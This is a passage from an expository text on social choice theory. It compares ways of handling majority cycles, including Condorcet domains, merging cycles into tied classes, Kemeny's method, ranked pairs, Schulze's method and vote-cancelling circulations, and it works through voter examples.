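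A domain's size only weakly predicts how well it covers the range of possible opinions. Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, measured coverage by the average number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn a random ranking into the nearest one in the domain. Across all the maximal domains for six options, the correlation between size and coverage was only 0.35. The number of triples with a never-middle option predicted coverage much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

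The domain with the best coverage has 32 rankings, fewer than the maximum of 45. In it, everyone puts option 1 either first or last, option 2 either first or last among the rest, and so on. If people with random rankings had to submit the nearest ranking in a domain of this kind, they would reverse at most a quarter of all pairs on average. That is a much smaller change than the low share of permitted rankings suggests, but still a substantial one.

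### Opinions with several dimensions

A shared scale is plausible when one issue dominates, but much less so when people weigh several. Suppose people judge three policies by how far each is from their own ideal point. If the policies lie on a line, the points halfway between each pair cut it into four segments. Each segment corresponds to one ranking, and the middle policy is never worst. If the policies form a triangle on a plane, the lines halfway between each pair cross at one point and divide the plane into six regions, one for each possible ranking. The rankings in neighbouring regions differ by a single swap, so the regions are arranged like the corners of the hexagon.

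A second dimension therefore makes every ranking of the three policies possible. The group is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if at least one region from each wheel contains no voters, which is unlikely in a large group with varied opinions. Three voters are enough to form a complete wheel, as the rankings of x, y and z by the voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle did in the earlier policy example.

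Never-middle conditions can allow for several features, but only if everyone organises them in the same way. Suppose a committee is choosing among two sites in a city and two in the countryside. If every member ranks both city sites above both country sites, or the reverse, no cycle can occur, however each member orders the sites within each pair. Inada called such preferences *group-separable*. A member who ranks the cheaper city site first but prefers a country site to the more expensive city site does not fit the pattern. People who trade one feature off against another often have such rankings.

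A single person with the wrong ranking can remove the guarantee, but an actual cycle usually requires more. Suppose A, B and C lie on a scale in that order and 5% of people rank B last. For the cycle A → B → C → A, a majority must prefer A to B. Apart from the 5%, only those who rank A, B, C prefer A to B, so they must make up more than 45% of the group. They must also make up less than 50%, or A would not lose to C. A cycle in the other direction requires the same share of people to rank C, B, A. Most groups that nearly share a scale will therefore have no cycle, which fits the low rate of cycles in political elections.

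Assuming that voters' rankings belong to a Condorcet domain is more useful before a vote than after it, because a group choosing its voting procedure wants to know whether majority voting can produce a cycle. After the vote, the group can check for cycles directly, and it may find none even if the rankings do not belong to a Condorcet domain. If the ballot allowed only rankings in the domain, people with other rankings would have to misreport them.

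A much weaker condition is enough if a group needs only a winner. Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that, with an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner always exists if preferences are single-peaked on a tree instead of a line. The tree may be a star, with one option at the centre and a branch to each of the others. Everyone must then rank the central option first or second but may order the others freely. The 19-voter example met this condition when D was added in second place on every ballot. D beat A, B and C, although those three still formed a cycle. Faliszewski and colleagues find that such sets can come arbitrarily close to covering all rankings as the number of options grows.

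## Treating a cycle as a tie

When people's rankings do not come from a Condorcet domain, a cycle may appear. A group can still get a consistent order by treating the options on the cycle as tied and ranking the other options above or below them.

### Merging the options on a cycle

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the majority graph, with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser.
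2. Sort the options into groups, putting two options in the same group if a chain leads from each to the other. An option that is not on any cycle forms a group of its own.
3. Merge each group into a single class, whose members count as tied.
4. Place one class above another if an arrow, or a series of arrows through other classes, leads from the first to the second.

If D is added in second place on every ballot in the 19-voter example, the arrows B → C → A → B put A, B and C in one group. D beats all three, so no arrow leads to D, and it forms its own group. D therefore ranks above a three-way tie among A, B and C.

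Graph theorists call the groups *strongly connected components*. A computer can find them in time proportional to the number of options plus the number of arrows, as *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) notes. For 1,000 options with no tied pairs, there are about 500,000 arrows, while checking every set of three options for cycles would involve about 166 million sets.

When no pair ties, we can also find the classes by hand. We list the m options from most pairwise wins to fewest and draw a line below the top k options if they have k(k − 1)/2 + k(m − k) wins in total. They always win k(k − 1)/2 comparisons among themselves, so they reach this total only if each of them beats every option below the line. The options between one line and the next form a class. In the example, D has three wins and A, B and C have one each. The top option needs three wins and has them, so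 we draw a line below D. The top two have four wins but need five, and the top three have five but need six, so the next line is at the end of the list and A, B and C form one class.

The classes cannot form a cycle. If they did, chains would lead from any option in one class through the others and back, so the second step would have put all their options in the same group. For the same reason, all the arrows between two classes run in the same direction. If no pair ties, arrows connect every two classes, so the classes form a complete order from top to bottom. *Modularity and Optimality in Social Choice* (2010) calls this order the *condensation* of the tournament.

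When two options tie, we can leave out the arrow between them. Some classes may then be unranked against each other, and several may have nothing above them. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) instead draws arrows in both directions, which ranks every pair of classes but merges more options. In the first section's four-person example, A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. With no arrow between A and C, A ranks above B and B above C. With arrows in both directions, A → B → C → A is a loop, so all three options tie.

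### The top cycle

The highest class is the *top cycle*, or Smith set, which is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) notes that these are also the options from which a chain leads to every other option. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. If there is no Condorcet winner and no pair ties, the top cycle has at least three members, and a single cycle runs through all of them.

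The top cycle can narrow the choice. In the Scottish ward of West Garioch, it contains three of the eight candidates. But it can also contain every option.

Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, prove that when a few people rank options at random, the chance of a top cycle containing every option tends to one as options are added. They studied this case partly because a small panel of raters may have to judge a huge pool of possible AI responses.

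In most of the exceptions, one option either beats all the others or loses to all of them. These two cases are equally likely, because reversing every ranking turns one into the other. With three people and 10,000 options, each has a probability of about 2.8%, so the top cycle contains every option about 94% of the time. Raters who share standards should produce fewer and smaller cycles than this. If raters share no standards, merging produces a single tie among thousands of responses.

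### The lattice behind the method

Merging fits naturally into the lattice of preorders described by Riess and colleagues. In that lattice, the meet of several preferences is the intersection of their judgements, and the join is the transitive closure of their union, which is the union plus any further judgements that transitivity requires.

We can complete the majority relation in the same way, by adding every judgement that a chain implies. The result is the lowest preorder in the lattice that contains all the majority results. Merging produces the same order. If chains lead from x to y and from y to x, then x and y are each at least as good as the other, so they tie.

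A cycle cannot be treated as a tie in the lattice that Curello and Sinander (2020) study in *The preference lattice*. They require every preference to rank or tie every pair of options, and order preferences by how strongly they favour certain options over others. In one of their examples, the join of two consistent rankings would have to place x strictly above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. No transitive preference can do this, so the two rankings have no join.

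Joins always exist among preorders because a strict preference can turn into a tie. A join keeps every "at least as good as" judgement, but it may add the reverse of one, which makes the two options tied.

Riess and colleagues also define a family of rules called *r-medians*. An r-median is the join of the meets of preferences over all groups of at least r people. It contains every comparison that at least r people support and every comparison that a chain of these implies. The definition has the same form as Danilov and Koshevoy's formula for majority rule, but it uses the lattice of preorders instead of the lattice of rankings.

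With n people, r = n gives the meet of all the preferences and r = 1 gives their join. (The paper's commentary has these two cases the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) For the 19 voters, the results are:

| Threshold r | Comparisons with enough support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | all three links of the cycle, plus some of their reverses if r is 8 or less | A, B and C tied |
| 12 or 13 | B over C, C over A | B above C above A |
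| 14 | C over A | C above A, with B unranked against both |
| 15 to 19 | none | all three unranked |

At thresholds of 13 and above, these are the same orders that the supermajority rules gave earlier. The r-median also works at lower thresholds, where cycles can occur, because it treats the alternatives in a cycle as tied.

Riess and colleagues simulated a network of 20 agents who used r-medians to revise their preferences over five options. Each agent had its own randomly chosen threshold. In every round, each agent took the r-median of its neighbours' preferences and joined the result to its own. The preferences always stopped changing eventually, because agents only added judgements and there were finitely many to add. Total disagreement between neighbours never fell, and in the example the researchers examined closely, neighbours who disagreed at the start ended up disagreeing more.

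This is weak evidence that such exchanges polarise people. The simulation counted a disagreement whenever one agent held that a is at least as good as b and its neighbour held that b is at least as good as a. Since agents never gave up a judgement, this count could not fall. Two agents with identical preferences would receive the highest possible count if they regarded all five options as equal.

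### Losing a unanimous preference

Merging turns the original 19-voter example into a single tie among A, B and C. The three-voter example also becomes a single tie, because the cycle x → y → z → w → x includes all four options. This second tie is a bigger problem, because all three people prefer z to w but the merged order ranks them equally. A group that picked any member of the top cycle could end up with w.

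This happens with the r-median. With a threshold of three, it ranks z above w and leaves every other pair unranked. With a threshold of two, it also accepts the other links of the cycle, which form a chain from w back to z. Lowering the threshold therefore adds comparisons but removes the group's only strict preference, z over w.

This loss can occur in other profiles too. Each of the three people ranks w directly below z, so w is in effect a slightly worse version of z. The options x, y and z form a cycle, and w joins it because w also beats x. The same happens with the 19 voters if we add an option A+ that everyone ranks directly above A. Like A, A+ beats B and loses to C, so it joins the cycle and ties with A, even though all 19 voters prefer A+ to A.

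Merging never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers z to w, an arrow runs from z to w, so w cannot be in a higher class. The preference can become a tie only when both options are in the same class.

### What a merged class means

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) defend merging in *The Condorcet set*. When the majority relation has a cycle, they count a full ranking as acceptable to a supporter of majority rule if no other ranking agrees with the majority on all the same pairs and at least one more. When no pair ties, the acceptable rankings are exactly those in which each option beats the one directly below it. Nehring and colleagues prove that all acceptable rankings place one option above another if and only if the first is in a higher class.

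On this view, a merged class accurately reflects the fact that majorities do not settle the order of its members. For any two options in the same class, some acceptable rankings place the first above the second and others do the reverse. The three-voter example has five acceptable rankings:

| Ranking | Pairs on which it agrees with the majority |
|---|---|
| y, z, w, x | 5 of 6 |
| x, y, z, w | 4 of 6 |
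| z, w, x, y | 4 of 6 |
| z, x, y, w | 4 of 6 |
| w, x, y, z | 3 of 6 |

The last ranking places w above z. Nehring and colleagues show that a group can reach any acceptable ranking by voting on one pair at a time and skipping any pair already decided by earlier results. If the three people vote on w against x, then x against y, then y against z, the results rank the options w, x, y, z. Transitivity then requires w to be above z, so the group never votes on that pair. Similarly, *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) shows that m − 1 majority results are enough to prove that one of m options belongs to the top cycle. These three votes prove it for w without the comparison between w and z.

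The defence works only if the size of a majority does not matter, because the test for an acceptable ranking treats a 3-to-0 result the same as a 2-to-1 result. If we also required acceptable rankings to respect unanimous preferences, the last row would drop out, and the remaining four rankings would all place z above w but still disagree about every other pair. Merging is therefore correct in that majorities alone do not separate z from w, but it does not follow that the group has no basis for separating them.

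Part of the problem comes from treating the members of a class as tied. If x ties with both z and w, then z and w must also tie. If the members are unranked instead, z can stay above w while x and y remain unranked against both. A group could therefore keep the order of the classes and restore any unanimous preferences within each class. The result is always a partial order. In the 19-voter example with D, this order places D above A, B and C, whereas the unanimity order leaves all four unranked.

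Eaves (2001), in *Trust-brokerage systems for the Internet*, comes close to treating a cycle as a tie. He wanted to combine the rankings of people who control access to databases, such as medical records, into a single hierarchy of users. His method merges some cycles into a "super-vertex", but he regards this as deferring the disagreement rather than finding the options equal. He also points out that merging does not help when a cycle includes every option, and that a unanimous preference remains valid inside such a cycle.

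Ties are more useful when each option needs a number. Stuart Armstrong's *Toy model piece #1*, a post he later marked as obsolete, constructs numerical values from a person's incomplete preferences. One of his examples of a cycle is the view that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast, which eventually leads back to the starting point. Armstrong merges each cycle into a single point and assigns numbers to the points, so all options on a cycle receive the same value. He expected such cycles to be rare.

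A group that needs a full ranking can also use other information to break the ties. In 2004, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proposed ranking options by their number of pairwise wins and breaking ties by Borda score. In the three-voter example, y and z have two wins each, and x and w have one each. The Borda scores give the ranking z, y, x, w, which respects the unanimous preference. Nehring and colleagues do not consider this method truly majoritarian. A majority prefers y to z and another prefers w to x, so swapping either pair would bring the ranking closer to the majority relation.

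### How one comparison can merge everything

Reversing a single comparison can turn a complete ranking into one tie. Suppose a majority relation follows a ranking of 100 options, except that the last option beats the first. The other 4,949 comparisons fit the ranking, but all 100 options lie on a cycle and merge into one tie. Nehring and colleagues compare this sensitivity to McKelvey's theorem about chains across a policy space. The three-voter example has the same structure, since its majority relation differs from the ranking y, z, w, x only in placing x above y.

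This is a particular concern if some comparisons are mistakes. *BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) uses merging to rank documents by relevance to a search query. A language model compares 10 or 20 documents at a time, and the algorithm infers further comparisons from chains of existing ones, so it doesn't have to ask about every pair. Documents on a cycle share a tier. The method was about as accurate as comparable ones and used 25–40% less text.

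In a test with GPT-4.1 on 43 queries, each with 100 documents, most documents stayed in tiers of their own:

| Documents compared at a time | Average number of tiers per query | Tiers with more than one document, all queries | Average size of these tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 85.3 | 126 | 6.0 |

Scores on a standard measure of keyword overlap with the query also varied about 40% less among documents that shared a tier than among equally large groups of neighbouring documents. This supports treating documents in the same tier as close in relevance, although keyword overlap is only a rough guide to relevance.

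Some of these ties came from the way the documents were compared. Comparing 20 documents at a time produced more and larger groups of tied documents than comparing 10, probably because language models attend less to the middle of a long list. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that one wrong answer could merge a long chain of documents into one tie, but their results suggest that this is rare with capable models.

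## Removing votes or comparisons until no cycle remains

Merging the options on a cycle discards every comparison among them, but a cycle can often be broken by discarding much less. In the 19-voter example, setting aside the 11 to 8 result for A over B is enough, because the other two results form the ranking B, C, A. Some voting methods set aside whole pairwise results like this, and another cancels individual votes against each other.

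### Kemeny's method

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959 that a group should choose the ranking that disagrees least with its members' rankings. Each person counts as one disagreement for every pair of options that they order the other way. For the 19 voters, the totals are:

| Ranking | Disagree about B and C | Disagree about C and A | Disagree about A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
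| B, C, A | 6 | 5 | 11 | 22 |
| C, A, B | 13 | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 14 | 8 | 28 |
| C, B, A | 13 | 5 | 11 | 29 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| A, C, B | 13 | 14 | 8 | 35 |

Kemeny's method therefore picks B, C, A. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, gives a shorter way to reach the same answer. Every ranking disagrees with at least the minority on each pair, which here makes at least 6 + 5 + 8 = 19 disagreements. Overruling a majority adds its margin to this total. The ranking B, C, A overrules only the majority for A over B, which has a margin of 3, so its total is 22. Kemeny's method thus finds the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal removes every cycle from the majority graph. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem.

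In the three-voter example, every cycle includes the arrow from x to y. Reversing that arrow, which has a margin of 1, gives the ranking y, z, w, x.

Three options have only six possible rankings, but ten have about 3.6 million. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding the best ranking under Kemeny's method is NP-hard in general. The difficulty comes from the part of the margins that circulates around cycles. Zwicker notes that without this part, Kemeny's method gives the same result as the Borda count, which takes only addition.

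Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with two voters, as Madarasi (2026) explains in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. When the two voters disagree on a pair, any ranking disagrees with exactly one of them, so the best rankings are all those that respect the unanimity order. But Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is already NP-hard with four voters, and they asked about three. Peters and Madarasi independently proved in July 2026 that it is NP-hard with three as well.

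OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction in Peters's proof, which Peters and Anthropic's Claude models formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. The construction starts from the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. This problem is known to be hard. Each point becomes six blocks of options that have two equally good orders, one for each group. Each link becomes two further options, which cause fewer disagreements if the ends of the link are in different groups. The best ranking therefore gives the best division, so a fast method for finding the best ranking with three voters would also solve the network problem quickly.

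*Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) shows that checking whether a proposed ranking is one of the best is also hard, and Madarasi extends the result to three voters. When there are many candidates, a losing candidate who doubts the official ranking may have no practical way to check it.

Madarasi also finds that, for any fixed number of voters from three upwards, the problem is NP-hard if some pairs may have two-thirds support or less. If more than two-thirds of the voters agree on every pair, the majority relation has no cycle and is itself the best ranking. With 19 voters, the problem is therefore easy if at least 13 agree on every pair and NP-hard if the guarantee is only 12.

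### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

Nicolaus Tideman's *ranked pairs* method, published in 1987, goes through the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest. It locks in each result unless that would create a cycle with results already locked in. For the 19 voters, it locks in C over A (margin 9) and then B over C (margin 7). It skips A over B (margin 3), because B is already above A through C. The ranking is again B, C, A.

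Markus Schulze's method compares chains in both directions. In Schulze (2018), *The Schulze Method of Voting*, a chain is called a path, and a path is as strong as its weakest link. One option ranks above another if the strongest path from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest path back:

| Pair | Strongest path from the first | Strongest path back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | B → C, strength 7 | C → A → B, strength 3 | B above C |
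| C and A | C → A, strength 9 | A → B → C, strength 3 | C above A |
| B and A | B → C → A, strength 7 | A → B, strength 3 | B above A |

So all three methods choose B, C, A and overrule the 11 people who prefer A to B. With only three options in a cycle this was bound to happen, since each method gives up the weakest link. With four options they can disagree. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, illustrate ranked pairs with these results:

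| Result | Margin | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 11 | locks it in |
| C over D | 9 | locks it in |
| D over A | 7 | skips it |
| B over C | 5 | locks it in |
| B over D | 3 | locks it in |
| A over B | 1 | locks it in |

Ranked pairs gives A, B, C, D. Kemeny's method gives the same ranking because it overrules a total margin of 7, less than any other ranking does. Schulze's method gives B, A, C, D. It ranks B above A because the path B → C → D → A has strength 5, while the only path from A to B is the direct one, with strength 1. Ranked pairs discards D's win over A before it compares A with B, whereas Schulze's method still counts that win in B's favor.

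Schulze designed his method to fix faults in an older one, *minimax*, which chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Minimax can choose an option from outside the top cycle, and adding several near-copies of an option can change its result. It can also choose the same winner after everyone reverses their ranking. Schulze's method avoids these faults, though the two methods agreed in almost 99% of cases in random simulations that he cites. He reports that, as of October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over four million members in total use his method. The software project Debian adopted it in 2003, and Google DeepMind uses it in the Habermas Machine, an AI system for finding common ground among people who disagree.

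In the three-voter example, Schulze's method ranks z above w and leaves every other pair unranked. The strongest path from z to w has strength 3, and the strongest path back has strength 1. For every other pair, the strongest paths in both directions have strength 1. The result is exactly the unanimity order, so it keeps the preference for z over w that was lost by merging the cycle into a tie. Schulze correctly calls the output a strict partial order. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2021) describes it as a weak order, meaning a ranking with ties, but x cannot tie with both z and w when z is above w.

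Schulze's method also takes much less computation than Kemeny's. Given the margins, his algorithm finds all the strongest paths in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of options. Sornat and colleagues' algorithm finds all the winners, though not the whole order, in little more than the square of that number. For 1,000 options, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Schulze's algorithm takes about a billion steps and theirs about a million. With the faster algorithm, counting the votes to obtain the margins may take longer than finding the winners.

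Ranked pairs is also fast if there is a fixed rule for breaking ties between margins. But *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) shows that determining the ranked pairs winner is P-complete, which suggests that using many computers in parallel would not speed it up much. Schulze's method can be split efficiently among computers. Without a fixed tie-breaking rule, deciding whether an option could win ranked pairs under some way of breaking the ties is NP-complete. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) shows that this is true with as few as eight voters.

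Todd and Volić object that producing a full ranking is an afterthought for both methods. They propose an alternative, BallotRank, which is adapted from the PageRank algorithm for web pages.

### One family of rules

Aazami and Bray show that ranked pairs and Kemeny's method belong to the same family. For each ranking, we raise the margin of each majority it overrules to a power p and add the results. The *p-ordering* is the ranking with the smallest total.

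When p is 1, the total is the sum of the overruled margins, so the rule is Kemeny's. As p approaches zero, every margin counts as 1, however large it is, so the rule overrules as few majorities as possible, which is Slater's method. When p is large, one margin outweighs all the smaller ones together. Aazami and Bray prove that if all the margins are different and none is zero, the rule gives exactly the ranked pairs ranking for every p above some value.

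For the 19 voters, three rankings each overrule only one majority, and these majorities have margins of 3, 7 and 9. The rankings tie under Slater's method, but every positive p gives the ranking B, C, A.

Another of Aazami and Bray's elections has four options and two serious contenders. The ranking B, C, D, A overrules one majority, for A over B, with a margin of 11. The ranking A, B, C, D overrules two, for C over A and D over A, with margins of 1 and 3. We can also change these margins to 7, 3 and 5 and give the remaining three results larger ones. The totals are then:

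| Power p | One margin of 11 against margins of 1 and 3 | One margin of 7 against margins of 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (Slater) | 1 against 2: B, C, D, A | 1 against 2: B, C, D, A |
| 1 (Kemeny) | 11 against 4: A, B, C, D | 7 against 8: B, C, D, A |
| 2 | 121 against 10: A, B, C, D | 49 against 34: A, B, C, D |

In the second election, the ranking changes at a p of about 1.26 and matches the ranked pairs ranking for all larger p. The rules therefore differ in whether several small majorities can together outweigh a large one. Two majorities always outweigh one in Slater's method and never outweigh a larger one in ranked pairs, while Kemeny's method compares their combined size with that of the larger one.

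Aazami and Bray also argue that powers are the natural choice. They require a margin's weight to vary continuously with the margin and never fall as the margin grows, and the ratios between weights to stay the same if every vote is counted ten times. Only a constant multiple of a power of the margin meets these conditions. The conditions give no reason to prefer one exponent p to another.

If no pair ties, each option in a p-ordering beats the one directly below it, since otherwise swapping the two would lower the total. Every p-ordering therefore follows the order of the merged classes, and only the order inside each class remains to be determined.

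### Tied solutions

Kemeny's method may produce more than one best ranking. If one person ranks A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, A, B, each of these rankings has four disagreements, and the three tie for best. If three people rank 30 options in ten blocks of three, all agree on the order of the blocks, and form the same kind of cycle within each block, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 best rankings.

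*Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) notes that the number of best rankings can grow exponentially, although there is always exactly one when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. A program that prints the first best ranking it finds may put A above C when an equally good ranking puts C above A.

A similar problem arises for a single agent with inconsistent preferences. niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* looks for the ranking that requires adding or deleting the fewest preferences. In computer experiments, the average number of equally close rankings rose with the number of options, although niplav had expected larger sets of preferences to narrow down the answer better. The average was about 3.4 for four options.

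Ranked pairs has a unique result if all the margins differ. Kemeny's method can tie even then, because different sets of margins can have the same sum. But small groups can't avoid equal margins. Three voters can produce only margins of 1 and 3, and in the three-voter example five of the six results have a margin of 1. Ranked pairs locks in z over w first, and its result then depends on how we order the other five. Any option except w can come first, since the possible rankings are y, z, w, x; x, y, z, w; z, w, x, y; and z, x, y, w.

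### Votes that cancel

Atkinson and colleagues wanted a method that always gives one answer and gives it quickly. Theirs works on the vote graph, which has an arrow for each direction in which somebody votes, and it removes individual votes. For the 19 voters the graph contains 19 × 3 = 57 votes:

| Votes | Number | Opposing votes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 13 | C over B | 6 |
| C over A | 14 | A over C | 5 |
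| A over B | 11 | B over A | 8 |

Votes that form a cycle cancel. For example, one vote for B over C cancels one for C over B, and one vote each for B over C, C over A and A over B cancel together. Every option on the cycle receives one vote for and one against, so Atkinson and colleagues see no principled basis for preferring any of them. A *circulation* is a collection of such cycles in which each vote is used only once. Removing a circulation removes as many votes for each option as against it.

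If the remaining votes contain a cycle, we can add that cycle to the circulation. So a circulation with as many votes as possible leaves no cycles, and chains of the remaining votes give a partial order.

We can find the largest circulation for the 19 voters by hand. Call the number of votes for an option minus the number against it its *surplus*. B has 21 votes for it and 17 against, so its surplus is 4. C's surplus is 2 and A's is −6. Removing a circulation does not change these numbers, so the votes left over must still produce them. Each vote adds only one to the surplus of a single option, so at least six votes must remain. Six are enough if four of them are for B over A and two for C over A. The other 51 cancel as follows:

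| Votes that cancel | Times | Votes removed |
|---|---|---|
| B over C, C over A, A over B | 7 | 21 |
| B over C, C over B | 6 | 12 |
| C over A, A over C | 5 | 10 |
| A over B, B over A | 4 | 8 |

This method ranks B and C above A but does not rank B and C relative to each other, even though 13 of the 19 people prefer B to C. Like the other methods, it ranks B above A even though 11 of the 19 prefer A to B.

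The surpluses explain both outcomes. An option's surplus is twice the amount by which its Borda score exceeds the average, and dividing it by the number of options gives the score from the decomposition of margins. The remaining votes must carry surplus from the high-scoring options to the low-scoring ones in as few steps as possible. B and C both have a surplus and only A has a deficit, so no vote between B and C is needed. If all Borda scores are equal, as when groups of equal size hold the three rankings of a wheel, all the votes cancel and the method ranks no option above another.

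### The strong maximum circulation

There may be more than one largest circulation. In the three-voter example, the surpluses are 3 for z, 1 for y, −1 for x and −3 for w, so at least four of the 18 votes must remain. They can do so in two ways if we keep votes whole:

| Votes left over | First circulation | Second circulation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| z over w | 3 | 2 | 2½ |
| y over x | 1 | 0 | ½ |
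| z over x | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| y over w | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Each of the two circulations cancels 14 votes, and so does their average, since we can cancel half a vote. The average leaves at least part of every vote that either circulation leaves, so it supports more comparisons than either alone.

Atkinson and colleagues define a *strong maximum circulation* as a largest circulation that leaves as many different arrows as possible. The resulting partial order is unique because largest circulations can be averaged. If one largest circulation left a chain from i to j and another left a chain from j to i, their average would leave both chains, and so a cycle. But the average is also a largest circulation, and a largest circulation never leaves a cycle. Combining everything that any largest circulation leaves therefore creates no cycle, and the result is the *strong partial order*.

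For the three voters, it ranks both y and z above x and w, but does not rank y against z or x against w. It keeps the unanimous preference for z over w. It ranks y above x because y's surplus is positive and x's is negative, even though two of the three voters prefer x to y.

A computer can find the circulation by solving a network-flow problem on the vote graph. Each arrow can carry a flow no larger than its number of votes, the flow into each option must equal the flow out of it, and the total flow over all arrows must be as large as possible. When every pair of options has votes, standard algorithms solve this in time that grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of options.

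We could find the strong partial order by reducing the capacity of one arrow at a time by one vote and checking whether the largest total stays the same. If it does, some largest circulation leaves part of that arrow's capacity unused. Atkinson and colleagues found a way to test every arrow in one calculation. They split off a tiny last part of each arrow's capacity and make flow through it worth slightly less. The best flow then fills an arrow only when every largest circulation does, and the arrows it doesn't fill make up the strong partial order.

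### As few votes as possible, or as many

Kemeny's method can also be described as removing votes. It removes the smallest number whose removal leaves no cycle, so it seems to be the exact opposite of removing the largest circulation. Between them is a third possibility, removing the smallest circulation that leaves no cycle. For the 19 voters, the three give:

| What we remove | Votes removed | Votes left | Order |
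|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest votes (Kemeny) | 22 | 35 | B above C above A |
| Smallest circulation that leaves no cycle | 47 | 10 | B above C above A |
| Largest circulation | 51 | 6 | B and C above A |

The argument for removing few votes is that a group should ignore as few of its members' preferences as it can. But Kemeny's method removes votes from only one side of a comparison. It drops all 11 votes for A over B and keeps all 8 for B over A, so A loses votes in its favor and no votes against it are removed to offset the loss. Removing a circulation takes away equal numbers of votes for and against each option.

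The argument that cycles of votes carry no information supports removing some circulation, but it does not by itself justify cancelling 51 votes when cancelling 47 would leave no cycle. Atkinson and colleagues reject the smallest circulation, which would seem the natural choice, because finding it is NP-hard and because two equally small circulations can lead to opposite conclusions. In their example with eight options and 12 votes, removing one set of six votes leaves a chain from option 1 to option 3, and removing another set of six leaves a chain from 3 to 1. The strong partial order leaves 1 and 3 unranked. The reasons for taking the largest circulation are thus mainly practical, since it gives one answer and a computer can find it.

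The two extremes are closely related despite their opposite aims. Suppose each option gets a numerical score, and a vote for i over j is satisfied if i's score is at least one point higher than j's. Kemeny's method finds the scores that leave the fewest votes unsatisfied. This problem is hard because every unsatisfied vote counts the same, however far it falls short. If we instead add up how many points each vote falls short by, we get the *hinge loss*, which is convex, so computers can minimise it efficiently. Atkinson and colleagues show that minimising it is the *dual* of finding the largest circulation, so the smallest possible total shortfall equals the largest number of votes that can cancel.

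The 19 voters illustrate this:

| Scores of B, C and A | Unsatisfied votes | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 22 | 55 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 35 | 51 |

The first row is best under Kemeny's method, but not under the second measure. There, each of the 11 votes for A over B adds three points, because A is two points behind B when it should be one point ahead. Giving B and C the same score reduces this to two points each, which removes 11 points from the total. The change also adds 13 points, because the 13 votes for B over C now fall one point short, and removes six, because the six votes for C over B each improve by one. The net increase from these votes is only seven points, so the total falls. The minimum is 51, the number of votes that cancel. The largest circulation therefore amounts to a softened version of Kemeny's method that tends not to put two options far apart when many people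 would reverse them.

The strong partial order can omit even a unanimous preference. Suppose ten people rank six options. Eight put p and q first, then s, then t, then u and v. The other two put u and v first, then s, then t, then p and q. In both groups, half the people prefer p to q and half prefer u to v. Everyone ranks s directly above t, and the majority relation has no cycle. The largest circulation still removes 86 of the 150 votes, including all ten for s over t, so the strong partial order leaves s and t unranked relative to each other. Giving s a higher score than t would satisfy those ten votes, but it would also push p and q further above u and v. The total penalty would then rise because of the two dissenters' votes. Kemeny's method, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all place s above t here.

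The method can also fail to put a Condorcet winner alone at the top. In Schwartz's five-voter example, three people rank C, B, A and two rank B, A, C, so C beats both rivals by 3 to 2. Removing the largest circulation cancels nine of the 15 pairwise votes and leaves B and C above A, but unranked against each other.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest a variant that first cancels opposing votes on each pair, leaving only the margins, and then removes the strong maximum circulation from the margins. This variant always ranks a Condorcet winner first. In Schwartz's example, it cancels eight votes and gives C, B, A. In the ten-person example, it cancels only the opposing votes, so s stays above t. For the 19 voters, it cancels 47 votes and gives B, C, A, the same ranking as Kemeny's method. For the three voters, it places z above x and w, and y above w, but no longer ranks y above x.

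## Impossibility results when the collective order may be incomplete

The methods that remove votes or comparisons rank B above A in the 19-voter example, although 11 people prefer A to B, because they also count votes involving C. Arrow's independence condition forbids this. A group that wants its ranking of each pair to depend only on the votes on that pair must relax another requirement, such as the demand for a complete and transitive order. Theorists have weakened this demand in several ways, and most of the methods this allows give somebody a veto.

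### When ties need not be transitive

Arrow requires both strict preferences and ties to be transitive. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed requiring transitivity only of strict preferences. Gibbard showed in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), written in 1969, that this helps very little.

Suppose there are at least three options and the method accepts every combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties. It compares every pair, its strict preferences are transitive, and it meets Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions. Gibbard proved that there is then a unique set of people, an *oligarchy*, with two powers:

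- If all the members prefer x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- If any member prefers x to y, the group does not rank y above x.

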